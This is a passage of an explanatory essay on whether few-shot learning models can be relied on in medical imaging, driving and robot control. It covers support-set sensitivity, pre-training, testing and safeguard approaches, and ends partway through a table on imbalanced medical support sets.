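# Whether few-shot learners can be trusted in medical imaging, driving and robot control

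## What a few-shot learner is and what it means to trust one

A few-shot learner is a machine-learning model that learns a new task from a handful of labelled examples, typically between one and sixteen per category. Conventional image classifiers can need thousands per category. A few-shot learner needs so few because its developers have already trained it on a lot of other data, and the new examples only have to connect what it learned from that data to the new task.

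Few-shot learners appeal most where labels are scarce. A hospital may see a rare disease a few times a year. *Few-Shot, Now for Real* (Silva-Rodríguez, Shakeri and colleagues, 2025) describes how a practitioner would respond, by gathering 4, 8 or 16 examples of each category and using them to adapt a model that someone else has trained. Driving has the same problem with scenes such as an overturned lorry or a loose horse on a motorway, which appear too rarely in recorded driving to fill a training set. In robot control, demonstrations are scarce because a person has to guide the arm through the new task for each one. A mistake in any of these settings can injure someone.

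### The n-way k-shot set-up

Researchers call a few-shot classification task n-way k-shot when the model must tell n classes apart and gets k labelled examples of each (Galan-Cuenca, Saval-Calvo and Gallego, *Are We Really Doing Few-Shot Learning?*, 2026). A 5-way 1-shot task therefore supplies five labelled examples in all, and a 20-way 5-shot task supplies a hundred. These n × k examples are the support set. The query set contains other cases from the same classes, and the adapted model's accuracy on the task is the share of these cases it gets right. A support set and its query set together form an episode. Benchmarks sample hundreds of episodes from one large labelled collection and report the average accuracy.

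The notation assumes equally many examples of every class, but a clinic collecting examples of a graded disease will rarely have as many of the severe grades as of the others. It also leaves out the earlier, larger round of training, called pre-training. This is a bigger omission, because most of a few-shot learner's accuracy comes from pre-training. *Text Is Just Another Shot in Vision-Language Models* (Bensaid, Ben Ayed and colleagues, 2026) measured this in vision-language models, which learn from paired images and text, so they can classify a picture with no labelled examples (zero-shot) by comparing it with the written names of the classes. Across eleven standard image datasets, a recent model of this type got 83.8% right zero-shot, 87.1% with one labelled image per class and 91.4% with sixteen. The older CLIP, adapted in the same way, reached 81.4% with sixteen images per class, which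 is below the newer model's zero-shot accuracy.

Most of those datasets contain images of everyday subjects such as pets, cars and food. Pre-training helps less with medical images, as the figures below show. In benchmarks, the pre-training images are also often of the same kind as the test images, which inflates the scores.

### How a model takes in the new examples

The simplest method needs only averages. Snell, Swersky and Zemel (2017), in *Prototypical Networks for Few-shot Learning*, pass each support example through a neural network $f$ that turns it into a list of numbers, its embedding. They average the embeddings of each class to get that class's prototype,

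$$c_k = \frac{1}{|S_k|}\sum_{x_i \in S_k} f(x_i),$$

where $S_k$ is the set of support examples of class $k$. A new case goes to the class with the nearest prototype.

Suppose the embedding is a single score. Three examples of class A score 2, 3 and 4, and three of class B score 7, 8 and 9, so the prototypes are 3 and 8. A new case that scores 6 is 3 away from A's prototype and 2 away from B's, so the learner assigns it to B. The boundary between the classes is halfway between the prototypes, at 5.5. Its position depends on only six labeled examples, so one wrong label would move it.

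Snell and colleagues also turn distances into probabilities, with a formula in which a class's share falls off exponentially with squared distance. In the example the squared distances are 9 and 4, so class B gets

$$\frac{e^{-4}}{e^{-4}+e^{-9}} \approx 0.993.$$

A probability of 99.3% is very high for a case half a point from the boundary. A real network learns the scale of its scores in pre-training, so its probabilities may be more reliable than those in this toy example. But the formula doesn't include the size of the support set, so three examples averaging 8 give the same 99.3% as three hundred averaging 8.

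On a benchmark of small photographs, Snell and colleagues got 49.4% right from one example per class and 68.2% from five, where guessing among the five classes would score 20%. Silva-Rodríguez, Fillioux and colleagues (2025), in *Full Conformal Adaptation of Medical Vision-Language Models*, tested class averages on nine medical tasks, covering tissue slides, retinal photographs and chest X-rays. Average accuracy rose from 50.1% with one example per class to 67.4% with sixteen. The same models scored 50.2% zero-shot, using only the class names, so class averages from one example per class did not improve accuracy.

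Instead of averaging, one can fit a small classifier to the embeddings and leave the large model frozen, meaning that its internal weights don't change. *Adaptation of Foundation Models for Medical Image Analysis* (2025) calls this linear probing, where the classifier is a single new layer. Bensaid and colleagues use this kind of classifier, and fitting it takes a tenth of a second on average on a consumer graphics card once the embeddings exist. But in the medical review's own comparison, linear probing performed worst of all the strategies, with an area under the curve (a measure on which guessing scores 50%) of 59.5%.

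Bensaid and colleagues add the class name to the training examples, and their account of why this works is worth following. Suppose images of a class scatter around its true centre with variance $\sigma^2$, and the embedding of the class name misses that centre with variance $\tau^2$. Given $n$ labelled images with average $\bar{x}$ and a name at $t$, the best estimate of the centre is

$$\hat{m} = \frac{n\,\bar{x} + \kappa\, t}{n+\kappa}, \qquad \kappa = \frac{\sigma^2}{\tau^2}.$$

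The class name counts as $\kappa$ extra labelled images. For the usual vision-language models, $\kappa$ is estimated at between four and eight. At $\kappa = 4$, the name carries four fifths of the weight with one labelled image and one fifth with sixteen. A 1-shot classifier of this type therefore relies mostly on the name, which is a problem for a rare disease whose name hardly appears in the pre-training text.

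A third option is to place labelled images in the prompt of a language model that accepts pictures, followed by the case to classify, without changing any weights or fitting anything. Martvel, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Learning for Wound Classification with Small Multimodal Language Models*, did this with photographs of ten types of wound, using models small enough to run on a laptop. The best model classified 58.0% correctly with no examples and 63.6% with ten random ones. When software picked ten examples resembling the case, accuracy rose to 87.2%. A simple vote among the most similar images, with no language model, reached 70.8%, so the model adds something beyond the search. On a second wound collection, the same model reached only 67.8%.

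Opinion on prompting in medicine has shifted quickly. *SMMILE* (2025), a benchmark built by eleven medical experts, found that most of the fifteen models tested were moderate to poor at learning from examples in a prompt. Less than a year later, *Synergizing Discriminative Exemplars and Self-Refined Experience for MLLM-based In-Context Learning* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reported results comparable to those of fully supervised models on twelve medical image datasets. This team too selected its examples carefully, and it also had the model write up its own experience.

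A robot policy is a model that turns camera images and joint positions into motor commands, so its output is a movement rather than a class. Developers usually build one in two stages (Chand and Villa Floran, 2026, *How Many Demonstrations Does a VLA Need?*). They pre-train a general policy on large robot and web data, then fine-tune it, adjusting its weights until it imitates demonstrations from the place where it will work. On a suite of ten simulated tasks that varies the objects, the best policy succeeded in 23.8% of trials with five demonstrations in total, which left at least half the tasks with none. On a suite that varies the objects' layout, it reached 75.0% with 25 demonstrations.

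With few demonstrations, performance depends heavily on the choice of pre-trained model. On the layout suite, five of the six policies reached 97–99% with the full 432 demonstrations, yet with 50 they ranged from 31% to 94%. *ScaleVLA* (2026) found that with five demonstrations per task, success in simulation rose from 39.4% to 77.4% when the pre-trained part grew from 2 billion to 552 billion parameters.

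Success rates are lower on a physical arm. In *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations*, Cowling (2026) taught a cheap table-top robot to put a green ball in a basket. After 12 demonstrations, a pre-trained policy succeeded in 16 of 40 trials and a policy trained from scratch succeeded in 1 of 40. After 100, the policy trained from scratch succeeded in 37 of 40, while the pre-trained policy stayed near 70%. Pre-training helped when there were few demonstrations but didn't raise the highest success rate on this task, though each policy had a fixed training length, which may have held the pre-trained one back.

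### Four quantities of data

Models described as having "learned from five examples" can differ greatly in the data behind them. Pre-training data gives a model its general abilities, and adaptation labels fit it to the new task. Calibration labels set the threshold of an uncertainty method, such as one that returns a short list of diagnoses meant to include the right one 90% of the time. Test labels measure how often the adapted model is wrong. The studies above used very different amounts of these data.

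| Study | Pre-training | Adaptation | Calibration | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snell and colleagues, photographs, 5-way 5-shot | 38,400 labelled images | 25 labels per episode | none | 75 cases per episode, 600 episodes |
| Silva-Rodríguez and colleagues, *Full Conformal Adaptation*, skin tissue, 16-shot | tissue images with text | 256 labels | the same 256 | 30,000 images |
| Martvel and colleagues, wounds | general images and text | 10 per prompt, from a pool of 1,219 | none | 250 images |
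| Chand and Villa Floran, simulated robot | robot and web data | as few as 5 demonstrations | none | 400 trials |
| Cowling, physical robot | data from many robots | as few as 12 demonstrations | none | 40 trials |

The wound study shows how the adaptation column can mislead. Each prompt held ten examples, but the software chose them from 1,219 labelled images. Labels used to tune a method's settings belong in the same column, since they also shape the model, but papers often leave them out. *The Blending Ratio Is Not Where the Performance Is* (2026) notes that the standard protocol for adapting CLIP "quietly assumes labelled data beyond the K shots". According to *Few-Shot, Now for Real*, medical benchmarks commonly allow a second few-shot set for tuning, which doubles the number of labels the method needs.

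Reusing labels across columns also causes problems. In the worked example, every support score lies within 1 of its class average, as expected, since those scores produced the average. New cases will tend to lie further out, so a threshold set on the support examples is too tight. On the medical tasks, Silva-Rodríguez and colleagues found that when they used the same labels for ordinary adaptation and then for calibration, the short lists missed the right answer more often than promised. Their remedy keeps the one set of labels but refits the classifier for every candidate answer to every new case.

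Test data can also leak into the choice of model. Chand and Villa Floran used the same 400 trials to pick the best saved version of each policy and to measure its success rate, so the reported rates are probably a little high.

The adaptation and test columns vary independently. A model adapted on five labels may be tested on five thousand cases, if someone has labelled them, or on none. On the skin-tissue task, a 1-shot model learns from 16 labels and can then be tested on 30,000 images, but only because the dataset's makers had already labelled them. Someone trying to detect a truly rare condition has no such reserve of labelled images, and anyone who did would be tempted to train on most of it. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Shimabucoro, Hospedales and Gouk, 2023) treats having no labelled query set as the realistic case, so the support set has to be used both to fit the model and to evaluate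 it.

### Trust as justified reliance

People talk of trusting things such as a maps app or a phone battery (Viehoff, 2023). Philosophers disagree about whether this is trust in the full sense, the kind one person places in another, but a weaker notion is enough for a classifier or a robot arm. *Trust & Trust-Engineering in Artificial Intelligence Research* describes some theories that treat trust as mere reliance. Engineers already have a corresponding measure, reliability, which is the probability that an item performs a required function under given conditions for a stated time.

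Reliance can be foolish, so it needs justification. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes justified trust, which minimizes the danger of trusting, from well-grounded trust, which removes it. Trust in a statistical model is never well-grounded in this sense, and what would justify it depends on how the model is used. NIST, the US standards institute, adopts the international definition of validation as "confirmation, through the provision of objective evidence", that something meets the requirements of a specific intended use. The US Food and Drug Administration's 2025 draft framework for AI in decisions about drugs is also tied to use. Mondaq's *FDA Proposes Framework to Assess AI Model Output Credibility* (2025) explains credibility in that framework as trust in a model's performance for a particular context of use.

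Trusting a few-shot learner means relying on it for a stated use with good reason. This requires knowing, with enough confidence, that its error rate is low enough for that use in the conditions where it will be used.

The acceptable error rate depends heavily on how the classifier is used. The best wound classifier of Martvel and colleagues was wrong on 32 of 250 images. That might be acceptable for sorting an archive of clinic photographs, but not for deciding, without human review, which patients with diabetic foot wounds can wait. A single overall error rate can also be the wrong measure because it counts all mistakes equally, and mistaking a diabetic wound for an ordinary cut may do far more harm than mistaking a bruise for an abrasion.

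The rate must be acceptable, and somebody must also know what it is. A model adapted on five labels might be excellent, but without test cases nobody could tell it from a poor one. A good benchmark average isn't enough either, because what matters is the rate of the particular adapted model on the particular task it will do. Shimabucoro and colleagues contrast a recommendation system, where each task is one user and serving a few users badly does little harm, with medicine, where a task may be detecting one particular disease and failure means systematic misdiagnosis.

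Conditions matter because an error rate measured in one setting may not hold in another. Cowling deliberately ran the main robot trials in about half the light used for the demonstrations, so those success rates are for dimmer light. The error rate may also change when retinal photographs come from another make of camera, or when there is fog on a road that the training footage shows only in sunshine.

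## Three views on relying on few-shot learners

A clinic that has adapted a model on five cases of a rare disease usually has no labelled cases left to test it on. Researchers disagree about whether to rely on such a model. Some would wait until it has been tested on far more data (the testing view). Others hold that five examples can be plenty, because the model learned most of what it needs in pre-training (the pre-training view). Still others would add safeguards that catch or contain the model's errors, and rely on the whole system (the safeguards view). Most of the researchers and companies quoted below were writing about something narrower than reliance, so few of them state every premise of the view they support.

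### The testing view

1. To rely on a model where an error can injure someone, one must know how often it is wrong on the task it will do, in the conditions where it will do it.
2. An average over many benchmark tasks does not give that error rate.
3. The support set does not give it either, because it is too small and has already gone into fitting the model.
4. Measuring the rate takes hundreds of further labelled cases from the setting where the model will work. Where labels are scarce enough to call for a few-shot learner, those cases rarely exist.

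So reliance has to wait for the test data.

Shimabucoro and colleagues argue for the second premise. They write that a benchmark average "cannot be used as a validation score for a single problem". They treat the data as a random draw of a task followed by random draws of cases from it. Adding tasks makes the estimate of the average more precise but doesn't reduce the spread of accuracy between tasks. Suppose the average is 75% and accuracy varies between tasks with a standard deviation of 10 points. With 600 tasks, the 95% confidence interval for the average (a range computed so that it captures the true value 95 times in 100) is 75% plus or minus 0.8 points, but the accuracy on the next task could easily be anywhere from 55% to 95%.

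The usual way to estimate a model's error rate from a small dataset is cross-validation, which means fitting the model on part of the data, testing it on the rest, and repeating with different parts. Gaël Varoquaux, who works on machine learning for brain imaging, argued in *Cross-validation failure* (2017) that the errors of this method are "inherent to small number of samples". In an ordinary experiment, a large effect can make up for a small sample. For example, a drug that cures nearly everyone can be shown to work with few patients. This doesn't hold for tests of predictive models. Using a bigger model doesn't make five test cases any more informative either. This matters because a defender of large models might object that Shimabucoro and colleagues ran their own experiments on small networks with little pre-training by current standards.

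For the fourth premise, Varoquaux and Cheplygina (2022), in *Machine learning for medical imaging*, ask for a test set of "at least several hundreds samples, ideally thousands or more". They also want the test cases to match the patients the model will serve, whereas common practice is to set aside a random part of the training collection. In their example, some X-rays labelled pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) show a chest drain, which is the treatment, so a model can learn to recognise the drain. It will then score well on test images from the same collection but miss untreated patients. Few-shot learning makes this error more likely, because if all five support images show a drain, nothing in them separates the drain from the disease.

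The testing view, taken strictly, justifies relying on a few-shot learner mainly where it is least useful, because a team with several hundred labelled cases hardly needs one. A team could collect the test labels after adaptation, by running the model without acting on its answers and comparing them with later biopsies. But for a disease that a hospital sees ten times a year, collecting three hundred cases would take thirty years. Testing is easier in robot control, because somebody has to reset the scene and judge the result of each trial but nobody has to guide the arm. A team with only ten demonstrations could well be able to run three hundred trials.

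Shimabucoro and colleagues found that some estimation methods consistently put accuracy too low, and they suggest that such estimates may be acceptable in some uses. They also propose new methods that would use the model's results on earlier tasks, which brings them closer to the pre-training view than their conclusion suggests.

### The pre-training view

1. A few-shot learner acquires nearly all the knowledge it uses during pre-training.
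2. The new examples mostly tell it which task somebody wants done.
3. Specifying a task takes far less data than teaching it.
4. A small number of adaptation labels is therefore no reason for distrust. What matters is how good the pre-training was and how close it came to the new task.

Reynolds and McDonell (2021) gave an early version of this argument in *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models*. They described the examples in prompts for the language model GPT-3 as "locating an already learned task". They argued that ten pairs of French and English sentences cannot teach anyone French, so a model that translates well after reading them must have learned French already. They showed that a prompt with no examples, only the names of the two languages and a colon, could do as well as a standard prompt with ten. *The Prompt Report* (2024), a survey of prompting techniques, makes the same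 point more cautiously, saying that learning from examples in a prompt "can simply be task specification".

A rough calculation shows why the third premise is plausible. Suppose a pre-trained model can already do a million tasks. Picking out one of them takes $\log_2 1{,}000{,}000 \approx 20$ bits of information, or twenty yes-or-no answers. A label that chooses among five classes carries at most $\log_2 5 \approx 2.3$ bits, so nine well-chosen examples could in principle be enough. The calculation assumes that the right task is among the million. If it isn't, the examples will select whichever known task fits them best, and with only nine examples, a wrong task may fit perfectly.

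In medicine, Moor, Banerjee and colleagues (2023), in *Foundation models for generalist medical artificial intelligence*, predict models that will carry out diverse tasks "using very little or no task-specific labelled data". A foundation model is trained on broad data so that others can adapt it to many uses. Moor and colleagues imagine a doctor who gives such a model the histories of ten patients with a newly emerging virus and asks whether the next patient has it too. They concede that a model may struggle with unknown diseases, and they offer the ten histories as the remedy. Their view is weakest here, because the model has no knowledge of a new disease from pre-training to locate and must learn something about it from the ten histories.

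Other medical authors emphasize the cost of labelling. Azizi and Culp (2023), in *Robust and efficient medical imaging with self-supervision*, object to narrow models that need newly labelled data at every hospital, and aim for "data-efficient generalization". *Foundation Models for Medical Imaging* (2026) describes diagnostic prediction "with minimal supervision", which is possible because pre-training on unlabelled images replaces much of the labelling.

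Robot companies make the argument by analogy with people. Physical Intelligence compares its general robot policies to a person who picks up a new skill by "drawing on a lifetime's worth of experience". Generalist AI's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners*, published in August 2026, describes adaptation from a few seconds of demonstration as closer to "reminding the model of something it nearly knows". The company's better argument is that a short round of fine-tuning teaches its model a new task while hardly changing the weights, so most of the skill was probably there before. Generalist AI also says that the tasks are simple and short, and that skills picked up from a prompt are more brittle than fine-tuned ones.

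Some driving companies go further and claim that their systems can adapt with no new examples at all. Wayve's *Driving the World, Sight Unseen* (2025) reports that a single model drove in dozens of cities, under human supervision, without local retraining, and says that it "applies learned experience to novel situations". Wayve does sometimes use local data. James (2025) reports in *Wayve's latest data makes the case for generalizable AI driving* that adapting to American roads took 500 hours of it, which is little for a car company but far more than a few examples. Waabi (2026), which builds self-driving lorries, moved its system to a new make of lorry without new training data and remarks that people in a new vehicle "don't have to relearn how to drive". That is true of two similar lorries, but in many countries a car driver has to pass another test to drive a heavy lorry, so licensing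 authorities evidently don't think that general driving skill is enough.

All four companies have a commercial interest in the claim, and some people who adapt pre-trained robot policies disagree with it. In *FOCA*, Nguyen, Diep and colleagues (2026) tested leading policies with few demonstrations and found that performance "degrades sharply as demonstrations are reduced". If demonstrations only specified the task, the tenth would add little and the thirtieth almost nothing. Nguyen and colleagues try to get more out of each demonstration by training the policy to anticipate how the scene will look later in the task. This would be pointless if the policy had nothing to learn from the demonstrations.

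The view also makes a stronger case that a model has an ability than that people can rely on it. Someone may grant that a model learned to read X-rays in pre-training and still want to know how often it misreads them. Moor and colleagues accept this, since their plan requires careful validation of every application. To justify relying on the model, a defender also needs the premise that its record on many related tasks is good evidence of how it will do on the next one. We accept this kind of evidence for doctors, who aren't tested separately on every disease they will see. For a model, this evidence is good only to the extent that the next task resembles the earlier ones.

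### The safeguards view

1. People are injured by what a whole system does, and a wrong output from one component need not lead to a wrong action.
2. A safeguard can catch some errors, or limit the harm they do, without making the learner any more accurate.
3. Checking the safeguard can take fewer labels than checking or improving the learner.
4. If safeguards stop enough of the dangerous errors, one may rely on the system even though one could not rely on the learner alone.

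In *From Few-Shot Segmentation to Clinician-in-the-Loop Medical Image Analysis*, Zhu (2026) discusses segmentation, which means outlining a structure, such as a tumour, in an image. Zhu holds that reliability has to come from tested rules about when to accept an outline, when to ask a clinician and when to hand over the case (deferral), and "not from model confidence or model scale alone". Better use of the support images cannot supply information they never contained, such as the anatomy of a patient after unusual surgery, but a clinician who looks at the case can.

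Silva-Rodríguez, Ben Ayed and Dolz (2025), in *Trustworthy Few-Shot Transfer of Medical VLMs through Split Conformal Prediction*, support the third premise. They seek "trustworthiness guarantees" from a small set of labelled cases by having the model return a short list of diagnoses, known as a prediction set. The guarantee doesn't depend on the model's accuracy, which makes it attractive for a weak learner. A poor model produces longer lists, which waste a doctor's time and can grow too long to be useful, but the right diagnosis is on them just as often. However, the guarantee holds on average across all patients, and it requires the calibration cases and the new cases to come from the same source.

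Robotics has a version of the view that needs no person in the loop. In *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (2023), a monitor watches a learned component, such as the vision system, and hands control to a backup when the component seems to be failing. The backup steers the robot into a recovery region, where it can stay safe without full information about its situation. For instance, a drone whose camera seemed unreliable might descend over an empty field. The designers have to choose the recovery regions in advance, but they don't need new ones for each new task the robot learns. The paper is about learned components in general, and few-shot learners are an obvious candidate for this approach.

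How much a safeguard helps depends on which errors it catches. If the learner is wrong in a share $e$ of cases and the safeguard catches a share $d$ of those errors, the share that gets through is

$$r = e\,(1-d).$$

If a learner is wrong in 20% of cases and a safeguard catches 95% of its errors, uncaught errors occur in 1% of cases. But both rates may be much worse for unusual cases. If the learner is wrong in 40% of those and the safeguard catches half of the errors, uncaught errors occur in 20% of unusual cases, and the low overall rate hides this. Zhu accepts this difficulty, writing that the confidence estimates used to decide when to ask for help "degrade precisely in the rare regime that motivates them".

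*Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) similarly concedes that "safety cannot be guaranteed in all cases" when a robot's safety filter, which replaces dangerous actions with safer ones, is itself a learned model. If even the filter's backup action looks too uncertain, the paper recommends that the robot halt. That is good advice for an arm above a table, but a lorry in the fast lane of a motorway can't safely stop, so the safeguards view is easier to apply where doing nothing is safe.

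### What the views have in common

The three sides disagree less than their conclusions suggest. All of them, including Shimabucoro and colleagues, accept that much of a few-shot learner's performance comes from pre-training, and Silva-Rodríguez and colleagues build their prediction sets on pre-trained medical models. All three also treat unfamiliar cases as the dangerous ones. In medicine, at least, they agree that some testing on independent data is needed before patients depend on a system.

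The three views differ about what to test. The testing view is that the adapted model should be tested on its one task, while the pre-training view is that much of the evidence can come from the same pre-trained model's results on other tasks. The safeguards view is that the complete system should be tested, including the people who take over its difficult cases. They can lead to different conclusions about the same model. For example, a tumour classifier might have no test results of its own, but be adapted from a pre-trained model with excellent results on other tasks and be used under a rule that sends every doubtful image to a radiologist.

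### Four questions on which they part

The three views differ on how much the choice of examples matters. If the model learns the task from the examples, five different images should give a noticeably different model, and the testing view implies large swings in performance. A good result at one hospital would then be weak evidence about a second hospital that adapts the same model with its own five images. If the examples only point to a task the model already knows, almost any clear ones should do, and the swings should shrink as pre-training improves. However, Reynolds and McDonell found that a single example could leave GPT-3 worse off than none because it treated the example as the start of a story to continue, so examples can also point to the wrong task. Supporters of safeguards can accept large swings, provided that a bad set of examples shows up as longer lists or more referrals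 to a person.

The pre-training view fails if pre-training doesn't carry over to a new scanner, road or workshop, so this question matters most to its supporters. They expect modest losses in performance. *AI-driven multimodal retinal imaging for early detection and risk stratification*, a review of AI for eye images, credits foundation models with "good performance with small labeled sets" and with less sensitivity to a change of site. Varoquaux and Cheplygina would expect losses that nobody can predict without testing in the new setting, since researchers have found drops between data sources in chest X-rays, retinal photographs, brain scans, tissue slides and skin images. Supporters of the safeguards view also expect losses, but think a monitor should detect that the images look different. Prediction sets would still need fresh calibration labels from the new site, which may not have them.

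The three views also differ on whether a handful of labels can measure the error rate. Supporters of the testing view think it can't, and that this alone rules out reliance. Supporters of the pre-training view think results on related tasks supply most of the estimate, and the new labels only adjust it. If they are right, estimates borrowed from other tasks should match the accuracy later measured in a large test. Those who favour safeguards hope to measure something easier, such as the one threshold that decides how long a list of diagnoses should be. But they still need errors to test a safeguard on, and a hundred test cases from a learner that is right 80% of the time contain only about twenty. A safeguard that misses one of the twenty appears to catch 95% of errors, and a second miss would double its apparent miss rate from 5% to 10%.

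Finally, the safeguards view depends on whether errors can be flagged and caught in time. It predicts that most dangerous errors come with some warning, such as an odd-looking image or disagreement between models, and that a person or a backup controller can then correct them. Moor and colleagues expect the warnings to improve with the models, because a system with broad medical knowledge should be better at recognising unfamiliar cases. Zhu doubts that scale is enough and points out that unusual cases are not always the ones a model gets wrong. Flagging whatever looks strange will interrupt clinicians over strange but easy images and miss confident mistakes on ordinary-looking ones. The testing view predicts that warnings will fail most often on rare cases, where the learner is also weakest, and that measuring how often they fail will require a large set of labelled rare cases.

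## How far the result depends on which examples are chosen

Accuracy should vary widely when the support set changes if the testing view is right, and only slightly if the pre-training view is right. Simple arithmetic gives a rough first estimate of the variation.

### Why a small support set gives an unstable model

Suppose the scores of a class scatter around its true centre with variance $\sigma^2$. The average of $k$ independent examples then misses the centre with variance

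$$\mathrm{Var}(c) = \frac{\sigma^2}{k}.$$

The typical miss is the square root of this, so halving it takes four times as many examples.

In the worked example from the first section, a new case scoring 6 fell just on B's side of the boundary at 5.5. Assuming the true centres of A and B are 3 and 8, and scores in each class follow a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma = 1$, we can calculate how often a different choice of examples would change that result. The boundary lies halfway between the two class averages, so with $k$ examples per class its variance is $\sigma^2/(2k)$. With one example per class, the boundary lands above 6 in 24% of random draws, and the case is assigned to A. This falls to 11% of draws with three examples per class and 0.2% with sixteen.

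*A Theoretical Analysis of the Number of Shots in Few-Shot Learning* (Cao, Law and Fidler, 2019) showed that when a learner compares a new case with class averages, the spread within classes affects accuracy through the factor $1 + 1/k$, where $k$ is the number of examples per class. The factor is 2 with one example, 1.2 with five and 1.06 with sixteen, so the first few examples bring most of the benefit. Adding examples never brings the factor below 1, because the new case also varies around its own class centre. The analysis assumes bell-shaped classes that all have the same spread, and real embeddings are less regular.

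### Early searches for the worst case

The most alarming figures predate today's large pre-trained models. In *On sensitivity of meta-learning to support data*, Agarwal, Yurochkin and Sun (2021) searched for the best and worst support sets on benchmarks of small photographs. Each task had five classes, with 400 candidate examples and 200 test images per class. To find the worst set, they tried every candidate for the first class, kept the one that gave the lowest accuracy, and moved on to the next class. On a task with snails, red peppers, beds, plains and telephones, accuracy started at 73.5%. It fell to 53.8% with the worst snail image and to 37% when the worst red pepper image was added. After all five classes, it was 2.9%, compared with 20% for random guessing.

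For prototypical networks, the class-average method, the results on one benchmark were:

| Examples per class | Worst set found | Average of random sets | Best set found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.1% | 63.8% | 84.9% |
| 5 | 18.3% | 80.1% | 90.4% |
| 10 | 27.3% | 83.0% | 91.4% |

The five other methods had similar ranges. The harmful images had correct labels and mostly looked typical of their class, so a person checking them would probably have approved them. Agarwal and colleagues also trained the models on the worst sets the search found. For one method, this raised worst-case accuracy on the training tasks from 9.7% to 93.5%, but worst-case accuracy on new tasks stayed at about 5%.

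An adversarial search finds support sets that random sampling would rarely produce. With 400 candidates in each of five classes, there are about ten trillion possible 1-shot support sets, and the search looks for the worst of them. Agarwal and colleagues write that such examples are "not prevalent". Their result is good evidence that careful labelling can't rule out a terrible support set, but it doesn't show how likely a clinic is to get one.

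Randomly drawn examples are closer to the clinic's situation. In *Worst Case Matters for Few-Shot Recognition*, Fu, Cao and Wu (2022) ran 500 random episodes with one example per class, using one of the best methods of the time. The average accuracy was about 69%, the best episode was close to 100%, and the worst was 37.3%. With five examples per class, the average was 82.9% and the worst was 60.5%. They also found that choosing a method by its average can be misleading, since one method averaged 3.6 points lower than another but had a slightly better worst case.

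These figures still overstate the effect of the examples, because each episode also drew new classes, some harder to tell apart than others, and tested the model on only 75 images. With so few test images, accuracy would vary with a standard deviation of about 5 points even if the model never changed. The total standard deviation was about 10 points.

### Repeated draws on pre-trained medical models

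Kang, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt-Anchored Residual Adaptation for Biomedical Vision-Language Models*, avoided both problems by keeping the classes and test images fixed and changing only the support set. They adapted BiomedCLIP, a vision-language model pre-trained on biomedical images and captions, to eleven datasets. For each dataset and number of shots, they drew 20 support sets and used the same sets with thirteen adaptation methods. When training involved randomness, they trained three times on each set and averaged the results, so that this randomness would not be mistaken for an effect of the examples.

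On a chest X-ray task with four classes, CoOp, a popular method that learns the wording of the text prompt, scored between 33.9% and 74.4% depending on which examples were drawn. The test set had 14,814 images, so test noise explains hardly any of this range. The scores of two newer methods varied by 17.3 and 30.5 points across the same draws.

Across all eleven datasets, the spread shrank roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of examples per class. For TaskRes, which learns a small correction to the embedding of each class name, the standard deviation between draws was 7.4 points with one example per class, 4.0 with four and 2.3 with sixteen. The square-root rule would give 3.7 with four and 1.8 with sixteen.

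Kang and colleagues also averaged accuracy over the worst fifth of the draws, which matters to a hospital that has only one support set and can't know whether it is a lucky one. With one example per class, this average was below the 54.4% zero-shot accuracy, reached with no examples, for all thirteen methods, in one case by 20 points. With eight per class, all thirteen were above zero-shot, though one only barely. However, plain accuracy makes the zero-shot model look better than it is, because two thirds of the test images in the skin dataset show ordinary moles, and a model that calls nearly everything a mole scores well.

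A small spread can mean that a method hardly uses its examples. Tip-Adapter, which stores the labelled images and compares new ones with them, had a standard deviation of only 0.6 points with one example per class because it hardly used the example, and it gained less than a point over zero-shot. Its spread grew to 1.4 points with sixteen, as the examples began to affect its predictions more. Something similar may explain an exception to the $1/k$ rule in *Few-Shot Contrastive Adaptation for Audio Abuse Detection in Low-Resource Indic Languages* (2026), where the spread stayed at about one point from one example to fifty.

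Kang and colleagues' method starts from the zero-shot prediction and adjusts it only to the extent that the support images agree with one another. This cut the one-shot spread to 3.3 points and gave the highest average accuracy. But on a set of tissue slides where zero-shot accuracy was only 30.4%, staying close to the zero-shot prediction reduced one-shot accuracy from 63.6% to 51.2%. Relying on pre-training makes the result more stable, but it improves accuracy only where what the model learned in pre-training is useful for the task.

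Some other studies found less variation. *Steering to the Point* (2026) adapted a model that outlines objects, using five labelled examples per class. It repeated this with three random draws of examples on each of six datasets, and the adapted model beat the unadapted one in all 18 runs. On the three medical datasets, the gain in overlap score, which runs from 0 to 1, varied by at most about 0.04 between draws. On videos of camouflaged animals, the gain ranged from 0.14 to 0.27. *FSDAM* (2025) tested a model that predicts where a driver should look and found only small changes across three random draws.

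Three draws of the support set are too few to find the bad ones. If one support set in ten is bad, there is a 73% chance that none of three draws is bad, and a 12% chance that none of twenty is. Some researchers still use a single draw. *Structured Output Regularization* (2025) compared methods on three medical image collections with five and ten patients per class, and ran each experiment once.

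With enough examples, it matters little which ones are chosen. *Vision-Language Model-Based Phase-OTDR Event Classification* (2026), a study of disturbances along optical fibres, found a standard deviation of 0.42 points between draws of examples, less than the 0.65 points that came from having only 720 test images. It used 128 examples per class, which is more than most people would call few-shot.

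The choice of examples therefore still matters after pre-training, at least with one to four per class. The testing view is better supported in that range, and the pre-training view becomes more plausible from about eight examples per class.

### When the examples follow real disease frequencies

All these draws of medical images for classification were balanced, but a clinic's own support set rarely is. In *Few-Shot, Now for Real*, Silva-Rodríguez and colleagues tested how imbalance affects performance on nine medical tasks, three each with tissue slides, retinal photographs and chest X-rays. They averaged every result over 20 random draws.

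They compared three kinds of support set. The standard kind is balanced. The realistic kind has the same total number of labels, but picks each example's class at random, in proportion to how common that class is in the training data, so a rare class may get no examples. The relaxed kind is also unbalanced but has at least one example of each class. With five classes and 20 labels in total, a disease stage that makes up 5% of cases is absent from 36% of realistic support sets.

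The table shows results with an average of four examples per class. The measure is balanced accuracy, which counts every class equally, however rare.

| Method | Standard | Relaxed | Realistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 50.1% | 50.1% | 50.1% |
| TIP-Adapter, fine-tuned | 63.1% | 52.0% | 50.0% |
| TIP-Adapter, not fine-tuned | 60.8% | 37.4% | 37.7% |
| CLIP-Adapter | 60.2% | 57.2% | 56.2% |
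| Linear probe | 59.0% | 55.3% | 54.4% |
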